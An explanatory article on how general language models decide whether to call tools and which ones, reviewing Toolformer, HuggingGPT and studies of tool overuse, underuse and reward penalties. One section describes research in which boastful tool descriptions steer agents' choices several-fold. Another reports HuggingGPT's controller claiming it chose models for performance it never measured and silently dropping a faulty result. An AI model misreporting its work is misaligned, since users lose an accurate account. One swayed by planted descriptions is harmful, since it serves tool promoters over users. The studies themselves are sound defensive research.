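# How a general AI model learns which specialist tools to use, and how reliably it delegates to them

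## What it means for a general model to delegate to specialist tools

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time predicting how the text so far should continue. Such models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, can write, translate, program and answer questions on a very wide range of subjects. Many of them still struggle with some tasks that much simpler programs do perfectly, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers. They also have no access to facts newer than their training data, such as this morning's weather. Developers address both limitations by letting the model send part of a task to another program and read the result.

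The general model is the *controller*, which some papers call an orchestrator. It decides whether to call a tool, which one to call, and what to do with the result. A *tool* is anything the controller can call. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function that runs outside the language model, where the model writes the call and supplies the inputs. This definition covers both ordinary code and neural networks, so one language model can be a tool for another. A *specialist* is a tool built or trained for a narrow kind of task, such as a calculator or a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

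Delegation works well only if the controller has some information about what each tool does well, where it fails, and what it costs. Very little of that information comes with the tool, as the mechanics of a single call show.

### One tool call, from description to answer

Suppose a user asks for the weather in San Francisco. A developer has already given the controller a *tool description*, often in a format that follows a shared standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting models to outside programs, gives a weather tool as its example. The description has a name (`get_weather`), a plain English sentence on what the tool does, and a schema (a formal list of the inputs). The only input is a location, described as "City name or zip code".

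The controller receives this description along with the user's question. If it determines that the tool is needed, it generates a *tool call*, a short structured request, and stops. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains the tool's name, the inputs "San Francisco, CA" and "celsius", and an identifier. The controller doesn't run the operation itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the developer's program, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, runs it and sends back the *tool return*, here "15 degrees", under the same identifier. The controller then uses the return to generate its answer, or calls another tool first. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) formally defines a call as a pair ⟨name, arguments⟩ whose arguments must fit the tool's specification, and treats everything after the return as ordinary text generation from a longer starting text.

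The controller has limited information about a tool. Claude receives the tool's schema and the result it returns, but not the code that produced the result. The Model Context Protocol also has fields for an icon, an output format and notes on the tool's behaviour. Client software must treat those notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol has no field for how often the tool is right, or on which inputs. A developer could put that in the plain-English description, but the standard doesn't require it.

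A model can also learn to use specific tools through training. Anthropic publishes its own schemas for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. Anthropic reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

The tool's result includes one signal about quality, an error flag. If the weather service is down, the flag is true, and the model can try again or tell the user. But the flag covers only failures that the software detects, so it stays false if the service sends yesterday's temperature by mistake.

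### Deterministic tools and neural tools

A calculator always gives the same answer to the same expression, and the answer is correct within the limits of its precision. *TOOLMEM* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts deterministic tools like this with *neural tools*, which are trained models and offer no such guarantee. Its example is two image generators, Midjourney and SDXL-Base. Both may draw a lively scene well, but SDXL-Base is better at rendering short text such as "Eco Market". A one-line description ("makes an image from a text prompt") would fit both equally, so it would not help a controller choose between them for a shop sign.

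A neural tool's quality varies from one input to the next, in ways that may not be documented. This matters more for delegation than randomness does, because engineers can set many neural networks to return the same output each time, and that output can still be wrong. An overall accuracy of 90% averages easy and hard cases together, so the controller needs a *capability profile*, which estimates how likely the tool is to succeed on each kind of task.

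A neural specialist is not always better than the controller, even at the specialist's own task. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that tools had brought little benefit in translation, summarization and sentiment analysis. For these tasks, the available specialists were mostly other language models, often smaller than the controller and similar to it in design.

### Four decisions in one delegation

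For example, a user might ask a controller with a search engine and an inflation calculator what a 1990 salary of $30,000 would be worth today.

First the model has to decide *whether to call* a tool at all. It may remember enough about prices to give a fair estimate. An unnecessary call wastes time and money, and it can make the answer worse. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models describe entities taken from real chat logs, with and without web search. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, search improved 44% of the answers that were factually weak or middling without it, but made 32% of the strong ones worse.

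If the model decides to call a tool, it must choose *which tool* to use. With five or ten tools, all the descriptions fit into the model's input, and it can compare them directly. With hundreds, developers usually add a retrieval program that shortlists some of them, and the model can choose only from those.

The controller must also decide *what to pass* to the tool, and it can get this wrong even when the tool is deterministic. If it enters the wrong year, the inflation calculator will return a precise but useless figure. Wu and colleagues saw an extreme case with Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on arithmetic word problems with very large numbers. With calculator calls capped at 20% of the problems, the model scored 0.14 out of 1. When free to choose, it called the calculator on 97% of them and scored 0.02. The calculator worked correctly, but the model often failed to incorporate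 it into a solution.

Finally, the controller must decide whether to accept the tool's result. If the inflation calculator returns 7,400 dollars, the controller can use the fact that prices have risen since 1990 to reject the figure, with or without an error flag. Wrong results are often much less obvious than this.

Errors compound across these decisions. If a tool is right 95% of the time when it gets the correct input, and the controller supplies the correct input 95% of the time, the tool returns a correct result only about 90% of the time. The user depends on the success rate of the whole path, from the call to the final answer.

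### When a call is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory is to choose the option with the highest V·p − c, where V is the value of a correct answer, p is the chance that the option produces one, and c is its cost. The cost can also include delay if someone puts a price on it.

For example, a controller might answer correctly 70% of the time on its own, at a cost of 1 cent. Using a specialist would raise its accuracy to 90% and the total cost to 10 cents. The table shows the expected result in cents.

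| Option | p | c | V = 50 | V = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 0.7 | 1 | 34 | 27 |
| Specialist, according to its profile | 0.9 | 10 | 35 | 26 |
| Specialist, if its true p is lower | 0.8 | 10 | 30 | 22 |

When a correct answer is worth 50 cents, the specialist yields an average of 35 cents after costs, compared with 34 cents for the general model. When a correct answer is worth 40 cents, the specialist yields 26 cents and the general model 27, although the specialist is just as accurate as before. The two are equal at 45 cents, where the specialist's extra 20 percentage points of accuracy are worth the extra nine cents it costs.

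Suppose the profile is wrong and the specialist's true p is 0.8. A controller that relies on the profile still makes the call at V = 50, and gets 30 cents of expected value instead of the 34 it could have had. At this value, the specialist is worth calling only if its true p is above 0.88, so a profile that overstates p by three points is enough to cause the wrong choice.

A more detailed profile of the specialist is also worth money. Suppose the specialist's 0.9 is an average over two equally common kinds of question, one it always gets right and one it gets right 80% of the time, while the controller alone manages 0.7 on both. At V = 50, calling the specialist only for the first kind yields 37 cents, compared with 35 for always calling it and 34 for never calling it.

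The rule gives a wrong answer a value of zero, which is too high when a wrong answer does harm. In that case, the rule should also subtract the expected harm. If a wrong answer costs the user 10 cents, the specialist becomes the better choice at V = 40, by 25 to 24.

Researchers use closely related rules. Wu and colleagues hold that a model should call a tool when the expected gain in its score exceeds the cost of the call, and that a model limited to K calls should make those with the K largest gains. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score each option as (1 − λ)·p − λ·c, with costs on a normalized scale. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only accuracy counts, to 1, where only cost counts. Dividing by λ gives the rule above, with V equal to (1 − λ)/λ.

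Estimating p is harder than the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity just before a possible tool call. For most of the open models, these classifiers predicted whether the model needed help better than the model's own statements did. Predicting whether the tool would help was much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. A controller can estimate whether a tool will help from records of past successes and failures, if such records exist.

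### The oracle

Researchers judge how well a controller chooses by comparing it with an imaginary one that never chooses badly. This comparison is most common for *routers*, controllers that only pick which model will answer a query, usually before any model has tried it. The imaginary router, called the *oracle*, has advance information about which models will answer correctly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues define its accuracy as the share of queries that at least one model in the pool gets right. No real router has those results before choosing, so the figure is an upper bound on a real router's accuracy.

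The oracle's score depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Suppose one model gets seven questions out of ten right and another gets nine. If the first model correctly answers the one question the second gets wrong, the oracle scores ten. If both get that question wrong, the oracle scores nine, and a router can't be more accurate than using the second model every time.

The room for improvement varies by benchmark. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026) measured it for a pool of 66 language models in *Routeability Before Routing*. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best single model scored 0.722 and the oracle 0.922. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the best single model scored 0.903 and the oracle 0.994. About three quarters of the models tied for the best score on a typical MMLU-Pro question, so for most of those questions a router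 could choose almost at random without lowering the score, though it might pick a more expensive model than necessary.

The same measure applies to the decision whether to call a tool. On Wu and colleagues' entity task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Choosing with hindsight would have raised the score to 0.94, with searches on 39% of the questions. Search could therefore add 0.09 to this model's score, but only if a controller could tell which questions to search on. The averages alone don't show this benefit, since always searching scored only 0.01 higher than never searching.

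### Two older forms of the problem

Computer scientists faced this choice long before there were language models. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University report that appeared in print the following year, asked how to pick the best algorithm for a given problem. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey of the field that grew from this question, defines the task as follows: given a set of problem instances, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance, build a selector that assigns each instance an algorithm so that overall performance is as good as possible. A router is a selector whose instances are prompts and whose algorithms are models. The field calls the oracle the "virtual best solver". Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that the analogy is incomplete because classical selectors often work with fairly stable features and performance tables,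 while a router has to go by the meaning of a prompt, and its success can depend heavily on which models are in the pool.

The idea that a network could learn this division of labour comes from *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), which trained several small "expert" networks together with a *gating network* that assigns each expert a probability of handling each input. Training raises an expert's probability for an input when it does better than the weighted average of the experts, and lowers it when it does worse. On recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, the experts divided the vowels into two easily confused pairs without being told to. Four experts needed 1,124 passes through the data to reach the target error, against 2,209 for a single network of similar size, though both ended at 90% correct on new speakers. On a harder task with ten vowels,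 *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) also found a gain in accuracy, with 15.1% errors on new speakers against 23.3% for a single network. But these gating networks were trained alongside their experts and were given the correct answer to every training case. A language model usually has to use tools that other people have already built, and often gets no feedback on whether a tool's answer was right.

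## Toolformer and the decision whether to call a tool at all

Ordinary text can supply some of this missing feedback. For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test," a model can predict "29" more easily if a calculator's answer to 400 ÷ 1400 appears just before it, but not if today's date appears there instead. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to train a model to decide whether to call a tool. The model, GPT-J, had 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is very weak by the standards of 2026, but the method shows clearly what a model can learn about tools from text alone.

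### How Toolformer filters its own calls

The researchers gave GPT-J a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. For each tool they wrote a prompt with a few example calls. GPT-J then proposed calls in a large set of web pages, wherever it gave a high enough probability to the marker that opens a call. A program ran these calls, and a filter removed the ones that didn't help. The researchers then trained GPT-J further on the same pages, with the remaining calls and their results inserted.

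The filter uses the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the text that actually follows:

L(z) = −(w₀ ln p₀ + w₁ ln p₁ + … + w₄ ln p₄)

Here p₀ is the probability the model gives the page's next token (a word or piece of a word) when the extra text z comes before the passage, p₁ is the probability of the token after that, and so on. The weights fall from 1/3 to 1/15 over five tokens, so a call counts as useful only if it comes just before the words it helps the model predict.

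L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the result: either with no call at all or with the call alone, whichever is lower. The filter keeps a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. Including the bare call in L⁻ matters because a question can give away part of its answer. "In which state is Scranton?" already hints that the name of a state comes next, and the tool should get no credit for that.

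For the sentence about the test, suppose GPT-J gives "29" a probability of 0.05 without the calculator's result and 0.80 with it, and the probabilities of the other tokens don't change. The loss falls by (ln 0.80 − ln 0.05)/3, or about 0.92, so the call passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1. If GPT-J had given "29" a probability of 0.60 without the result, the loss would fall by only 0.10 and the filter would reject the call at either threshold.

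The scores for tool calls on real web pages mostly make sense. In a passage about temperatures on Venus, dividing 735 by 499 scored 1.59. In a medical text that reported "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J generated a meaningless call to divide 85 by 23, which scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned an irrelevant passage about a hit single. Schick and colleagues suggest that a little of this noise is useful because it trains the model not to follow every result blindly.

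### What Toolformer learned

The table shows percentage scores for the trained model with tool calls blocked, the same model with tool calls allowed, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model about 25 times larger.

| Test | Calls blocked | Calls allowed | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic problems) | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
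| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

On arithmetic and dates, tools more than made up for the difference in size. They helped much less on TriviaQA, where the model relied on a crude search engine and could not rephrase a failed query. In the same experiments, GPT-2 models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from tools.

These scores are weaker evidence of how well Toolformer decides when to call a tool than they seem. During testing, the researchers let the model start a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, and it called a tool on 98.1% of the T-REx questions. When the marker had to be the single most likely token, the model called a tool on 40.3% of the questions and scored 47.8. Under this stricter rule it was somewhat selective. It scored 44.3 on the questions it answered without a tool, well above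 its average of 34.9 on all questions with calls blocked, so it was mostly skipping the easier ones. That selectivity disappeared under the looser rule. Toolformer had learned something about when to call, but it got its best results by calling almost every time, and nothing in its training penalized calls.

The filter also can't teach a model which of several similar tools is better, because it compares each call with making no call, not with a call to another tool. A developer could run two translation systems on the same passages and compare the scores, but Toolformer doesn't do this. Even then, the scores would measure how well each tool's output helps the model predict the next few words of a web page. If the page contains a mistake, a tool that returns the correct figure can score worse than one that returns the wrong figure.

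### Necessity depends on the model

In Toolformer's filter, whether a call counts as useful depends on what the model can already predict. Many later tests of tool use instead give each question a fixed label, "needs a tool" or "doesn't", for every model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) returned to a definition that varies by model. Each model answered a question ten times without tools, and a tool counted as necessary for that model if even one answer was wrong.

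They then offered four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Depending on the model, they called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and missed necessary ones on only 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B missed necessary calls on 39.0%. On TruthfulQA, even Qwen3-8B missed necessary calls more often than it made needless ones, so a model's bias on one kind of task doesn't predict its bias on another.

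Under this strict definition, a model that gets a sum right nine times in ten still "needs" a calculator. Increasing the number of runs from ten to fifteen raises the average share of arithmetic problems that need one from 32.0% to 34.7%. Some of the missed calls are therefore on problems the model would usually have got right without the tool.

To find where the errors arise, Cheng and colleagues used *linear probes*. A probe takes the list of numbers h that the model computes at one layer for one token, and predicts yes if w·h + b is above zero, where training sets w and b. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. The necessity probe worked fairly well on arithmetic at many positions in most of the models, but was weaker on TruthfulQA. At the last layer of the last token, which determines the model's next output,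 the two probes' directions w were almost perpendicular, so the information about need had very little to do with whether the model called a tool. In a check on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two directions was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Cheng and colleagues traced individual questions in two of the models and found that most of the wrong decisions came on questions where the necessity probe had been right. They call this the knowing-doing gap. A further experiment gives a minimum for its size. On questions that the probes had not seen in training, the researchers forced or blocked a tool call according to the necessity probe. Wrong decisions on arithmetic fell from 41.58% to 9.42% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.83% to 14.75% for Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining errors are the probe's own, so at least 77% of Qwen3-8B's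 original errors, and 61% of Llama's, must have come on problems where the probe was right. On TruthfulQA, the same calculation gives minimums of only 35% and 45%.

Saying that the model "knows" when it needs a tool overstates what the probe detects. Long arithmetic expressions are usually hard, so the probe may partly be detecting length. Cheng and colleagues showed that pushing the model's internal activity along the call direction corrected between 66% and 100% of its wrong decisions, but they did no such causal test for the necessity signal. When the models were asked whether they needed a tool, their yes-or-no answers correlated only weakly with actual need, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question.

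Calling a tool when a classifier judges it necessary does not always improve a model's score. Wu and colleagues let their classifier of need control when Mistral-Small-3.1, a French open model, used tools. On the task of describing entities, where the model had previously made no searches, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. On word problems with very large numbers, the same kind of control raised its calculator use from 5% to 43% of the problems but lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.43.

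### Overuse

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured needless tool calls in sixteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model first attempted every problem in a grade-school mathematics set eight times without tools. The researchers labelled a problem "simple" for that model if at least half of its answers were correct, and "complex" otherwise. They then gave the model a Python interpreter, which it could use or ignore.

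The models averaged about 0.93 calls per simple problem and only slightly more per complex one. With tools, the leading models' average accuracy rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on complex problems but fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple ones. Part of both changes may come from how the problems were sorted. Some problems landed in a model's simple group because of lucky runs, so the model would score a little lower on that group in a repeat, even without tools. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on simple problems while making only 0.10 calls per problem, so the calls alone are unlikely to explain the whole drop. But the largest drops, such as Llama-3.2-3B's from 88.6% to 39.4%, are too big to be explained by the sorting.

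In a separate test, the models received a request and a set of tools that were all irrelevant to it, so the right decision was to call none of them. The leading models made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and the open models 62.5%.

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes. One is that models misjudge what they can do unaided. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, yet often made none on problems it almost always got wrong, with accuracy estimated from 1,024 unaided answers per problem. The researchers trained models to prefer correct solutions with few calls over solutions with many. In ReTool-32B, a model trained for mathematics with code, this cut calls by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3%. This result is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because training on those preferences would reduce calls whatever the reason for them.

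The other proposed cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. In the rule V·p − c, this sets c to zero, so any increase in p justifies another call. During this training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. The evidence for this cause is better, because changing the reward reversed the trend.

### Underuse

Models, like people, both over-rely and under-rely on aids. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen models on 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 strictly required tools (for live data or private records, for example), 398 required none, and the rest mixed the two. The models were asked only to list the tools a task needed in one setting, and to carry out the task freely in another.

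On the tasks that required tools, every model's lists of tools averaged at least 96% accuracy. But DeepSeek-R1 listed the right tools without making the matching calls on 45.5% of these tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 9.4%. Li and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to omitted calls.

The table shows, in per cent, how well the tools each model used matched the required ones and how often the model made no call when none was needed.

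| Model | Match on tasks that require tools | No call on tasks that require none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.9 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 96.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 97.2 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.5 makes necessary tool calls much more reliably than GPT-5, but it is also much more likely to make unnecessary ones. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it acts, has the same two effects on Claude and Qwen. This looks more like a greater willingness to call tools in general than better judgment about when to call them. Gemini 3 Pro is an exception, as it did better than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on tasks that required tools and avoided calls equally often on the others. The knowing-doing gap appears here too, since GPT-5.5 correctly listed no tools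 for 68% of the tasks that required none but then called one anyway on two thirds of those.

Li and colleagues use the same labels for every model, which Cheng and colleagues object to, so some calls labelled needless may have helped a weaker model. The needless calls also did less harm than in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max called tools on about 81% of the tasks that required none and still completed 96% of those tasks correctly. In cases like this, overuse mainly wastes money and time, while a missed call for live data leaves the model to guess.

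### Penalties for needless calls

The obvious remedy is to penalize calls during training. Zeng and colleagues continued training two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.05 for each call. Calls fell by 66.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy fell by about one point in the smaller model and rose by less than one point in the larger. The smaller model's accuracy fell more than its average on the 2024 problems of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 35.8%.

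Without a penalty for extra calls, a model can learn to make far too many. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a chemistry model whose reward depended only on whether it had made all the required calls. It learned to make 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without answering. A reward based only on precision, the share of calls that are correct, has the opposite flaw. In *ASTRA* (2026), it sharply shortened the model's interactions, while a reward that combined precision with completeness kept training stable.

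*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training may lead a model to avoid tools before it has learned what they are good for. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) report that tool use collapsed when they reproduced OTC, a 2025 method that rewards correct answers more when they use fewer calls. A model with 27 billion parameters ended up making 0.01 calls per attempt. OTC compares a model's attempts with its own correct attempt that used the fewest calls, so the standard gets stricter as the model makes fewer calls.

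Reports conflict on how OTC affects accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lowered accuracy on mathematics by up to 14.2%, and that its own penalty, which accounts for problem difficulty, cut calls by 44.4% while accuracy on AIME rose by 6.6 points. The two methods ran with different limits on the number of calls, so their results aren't directly comparable. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), where a model checks scientific claims against charts and text, adding OTC's term cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two tests.

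Much probably depends on how many of the removed calls were unnecessary. Ye and colleagues had another model review 221 attempts by Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a test of long research-like tasks, and it classified 68% of the calls as removable. Their method fixes a budget of calls for each task before training starts. An extra call uses a third of the budget on a task that should take three calls, but a tenth on one that should take ten. A repeated call counts twice. Skipping required evidence also counts against the budget, so a model can't score well by doing nothing. Correct answers always score higher than wrong ones, however many calls they use.

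On GAIA, in its low-effort setting, this halved the 27-billion-parameter model's calls, from 10.7 to 5.2 per task, and raised its success rate from 51.3% to 57.4%. In a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of the reduction came from runs that would otherwise have hit the limit of twenty calls, nearly all of which ended in a wrong answer. But the reviewing model had rated about a fifth of the calls that this smaller model stopped making as necessary. The smaller model's success rate also fell on all four other sets of questions, most of which take just two steps to answer, because there were few unnecessary calls to remove and the training removed useful ones instead.

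Other methods make the reward depend on whether a question requires the tool. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalizes extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from memory. *ToolVision* (2026) compares runs with and without image tools before reinforcement learning begins, then gives a bonus for successful tool use only on questions where the tools had helped. Both rewards use something close to Cheng and colleagues' definition of necessity. A penalty based on the number of calls treats a free calculator and an expensive language model alike, so *ToolOrchestra* (2025) includes the price of each call in its reward.

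## HuggingGPT and choosing tools by their written descriptions

Toolformer had five tools that mostly did different jobs, so it seldom had to choose between two that did the same one. But in a public library like Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models, many models do the same job, such as labeling photographs, and a controller has to pick one without having tried any of them. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) relied on the descriptions that developers had written for their own models, which were the easiest information to get.

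### How HuggingGPT picks a model

HuggingGPT uses a general language model from OpenAI, such as GPT-3.5, as its controller. The controller splits the user's request into tasks and picks a specialist model for each. The system runs those models, and the controller writes an answer from their results.

Every task in the plan must belong to one of 24 types, such as translation or object detection. The controller gives each task a number, its inputs, and a list of the earlier tasks it depends on. If task 1 needs a picture from task 0, the plan contains a placeholder that the system replaces with the picture when task 0 finishes.

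To pick a model for a task, the system first discards every model of the wrong type. It ranks the rest by their number of downloads from Hugging Face and keeps the top few. It then puts their names, metadata and descriptions into a prompt, and the controller returns the name of one model and a reason for choosing it.

The descriptions therefore matter only in the last step. Popularity determines which models reach that step, so the controller can't choose a new model with few downloads, however good it is. Shen and colleagues defend the ranking in a footnote, suggesting that downloads reflect a model's quality "to some extent".

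In one HuggingGPT example, a user supplied a photograph and asked for as detailed a description as possible. The controller planned five tasks: captioning, classification, object detection, segmentation (marking which parts of the image belong to which object) and answering a question about the image. The captioning model returned "a family of four dogs are playing in the grass". The classifier gave the Rhodesian ridgeback breed a score of 93.8%. The segmentation model marked dogs, grass and trees, and the question-answering model returned "dogs" with a score of 84.9%. The controller combined these results into a few paragraphs and named the model that produced each one.

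It also told the user that it had picked the models for their training and performance, although HuggingGPT had not measured how any of them performed. In another example, the user asked how many objects were in a picture of an airport, and the controller gave the object detector's number of downloads as one of its reasons for choosing it.

In the published record of the dog example, the object detector's results list a bus, an airplane and a person, each with a score above 99%. Shen and colleagues may have copied these results from the airport example by mistake. If the results are genuine, the detector made an obvious error, and the controller left it out of its answer without telling the user.

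Three experts rated HuggingGPT on 130 requests. When GPT-3.5 was the controller, they judged that the choice of models was reasonable 84% of the time and that the final answer satisfied the request 63% of the time. They rated only whether the chosen model suited the task, so a choice could count as reasonable even if another model on the shortlist would have done better.

### The same tool with a different description

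HuggingGPT's method relies on descriptions being a good guide to what tools can do. But developers have an interest in making their tools sound good, and nothing forces a description to match the tool's behaviour. The description of one candidate in HuggingGPT's library begins "If you already know T5, FLAN-T5 is just better at everything" (T5 is an older Google model).

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording of a tool's description matters. They used requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard benchmark, each of which came with the one tool it needed. They added a copy of the tool with the same inputs and edited only the copy's description. The model could call either version or both. A version scored a point if the model called it at least once and never with wrong inputs.

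The order of the tools had a large effect even when both had the same unedited description. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second one correctly. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders, for 516 cases per edit.

The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited version as the original.

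| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the tool is the best and deserves priority | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim that developers actively maintain it | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Claim that a well-known company trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Longer wording | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All of these combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

An unsupported claim that a tool was the best was far more effective at getting models to choose it than a usage example, even though an example gives the model information it can use. The edits barely changed the models' overall success because both versions of the tool worked equally well. In a real marketplace, though, a tool with a boastful description could work worse than the alternatives.

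Faghih and colleagues then compared the edits on ten models. The claim of superiority increased a tool's use on all of them, but to very different degrees. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, correctly used the version with this claim in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. For ToolACE-2-8B, an open model trained to use tools, the figures were 65.1% and 18.9%. Claims of active maintenance worked best on OpenAI's models, while usage examples worked best on open ones. Combining the edits sometimes weakened the effect. o4-mini used the combined version in 45.4% of cases and the original in 37.8%, so adding the other edits removed most of the advantage that the claim of superiority had on its own.

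### Different tools that do the same job

These edits were artificial, and some were blatant advertising. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for similar favouritism among real tools with their developers' own descriptions. They assembled ten groups of five tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. The tools within each group did the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that all five tools could handle. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the list of tools so that each tool came first once.

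They measured bias as the distance between the model's choices and an even split:

δ = ½ (|P₁ − 1/K| + |P₂ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

K is the number of tools, P₁ is the share of choices that went to the first tool, P₂ is the share that went to the second, and so on. If a model picks one of five tools 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time, δ is ½ (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4. To make the split even, 40% of the choices would have to go to a different tool. With five tools, δ can't exceed 0.8. The researchers calculated the same measure for positions in the list.

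Across seven models, δ ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for tools and from 0.17 to 0.50 for positions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the lowest figure for tools and the highest for positions. When no tool stood out, the models tended to choose by position. Most of the newer models also favoured the same tools, so a developer whose tool one model rarely picks can't expect the others to pick it more often.

An even split is ideal only if the tools are equally good. Blankenstein and colleagues matched the tools by function, not by accuracy or speed, so some of the favourites may have been better than the alternatives, although the models had little evidence of quality when choosing.

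The researchers had difficulty predicting which tool a model would favour from seven features, including the tool's age, the length of its description and the number of promotional words in it. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the meaning of the user's request, but its correlation with a tool's share of choices was only 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Together, the seven features explained 14% of the variation for GPT-4.1 mini, about what seven meaningless features would explain on average in a set of only fifty tools. The highest figure for any model was 39%.

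Experiments gave clearer evidence that descriptions matter. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in a group sometimes reversed their popularity, but had little effect in other groups. Some preferences may come from training. After further training on 3.5 million tokens of text that kept mentioning one language-identification tool, Qwen3-8B chose that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%.

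A controller usually decides together which tools can do the job and which of those to use. One remedy for bias in tool choice is to separate these decisions. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request, and a program picks one of them at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the average of the two bias measures from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools the smaller model listed were suitable, and it found 88.6% of the suitable ones. It did worst when only two tools were suitable, finding 77% of them.

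This makes the choice fairer, but it doesn't find the best tool. If one translation tool is right 90% of the time and another 70%, a random choice between them is right 80% of the time. That is better than always using the worse tool because of how it is described, but a controller with a reliable profile of each tool's capabilities would get 90%. Faghih and colleagues argue for something closer to such a profile, a record of each tool's past behavior that other agents could contribute to. Two systems already use more than the developer's wording. ToolOrchestra has a model write descriptions from trial runs, and TOOLMEM gives the controller notes drawn from experience.

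### What newer models respond to

Newer models still have some of these biases. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tools that differed in only one part of their listing. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models picked the first one in at least 92% of trials.

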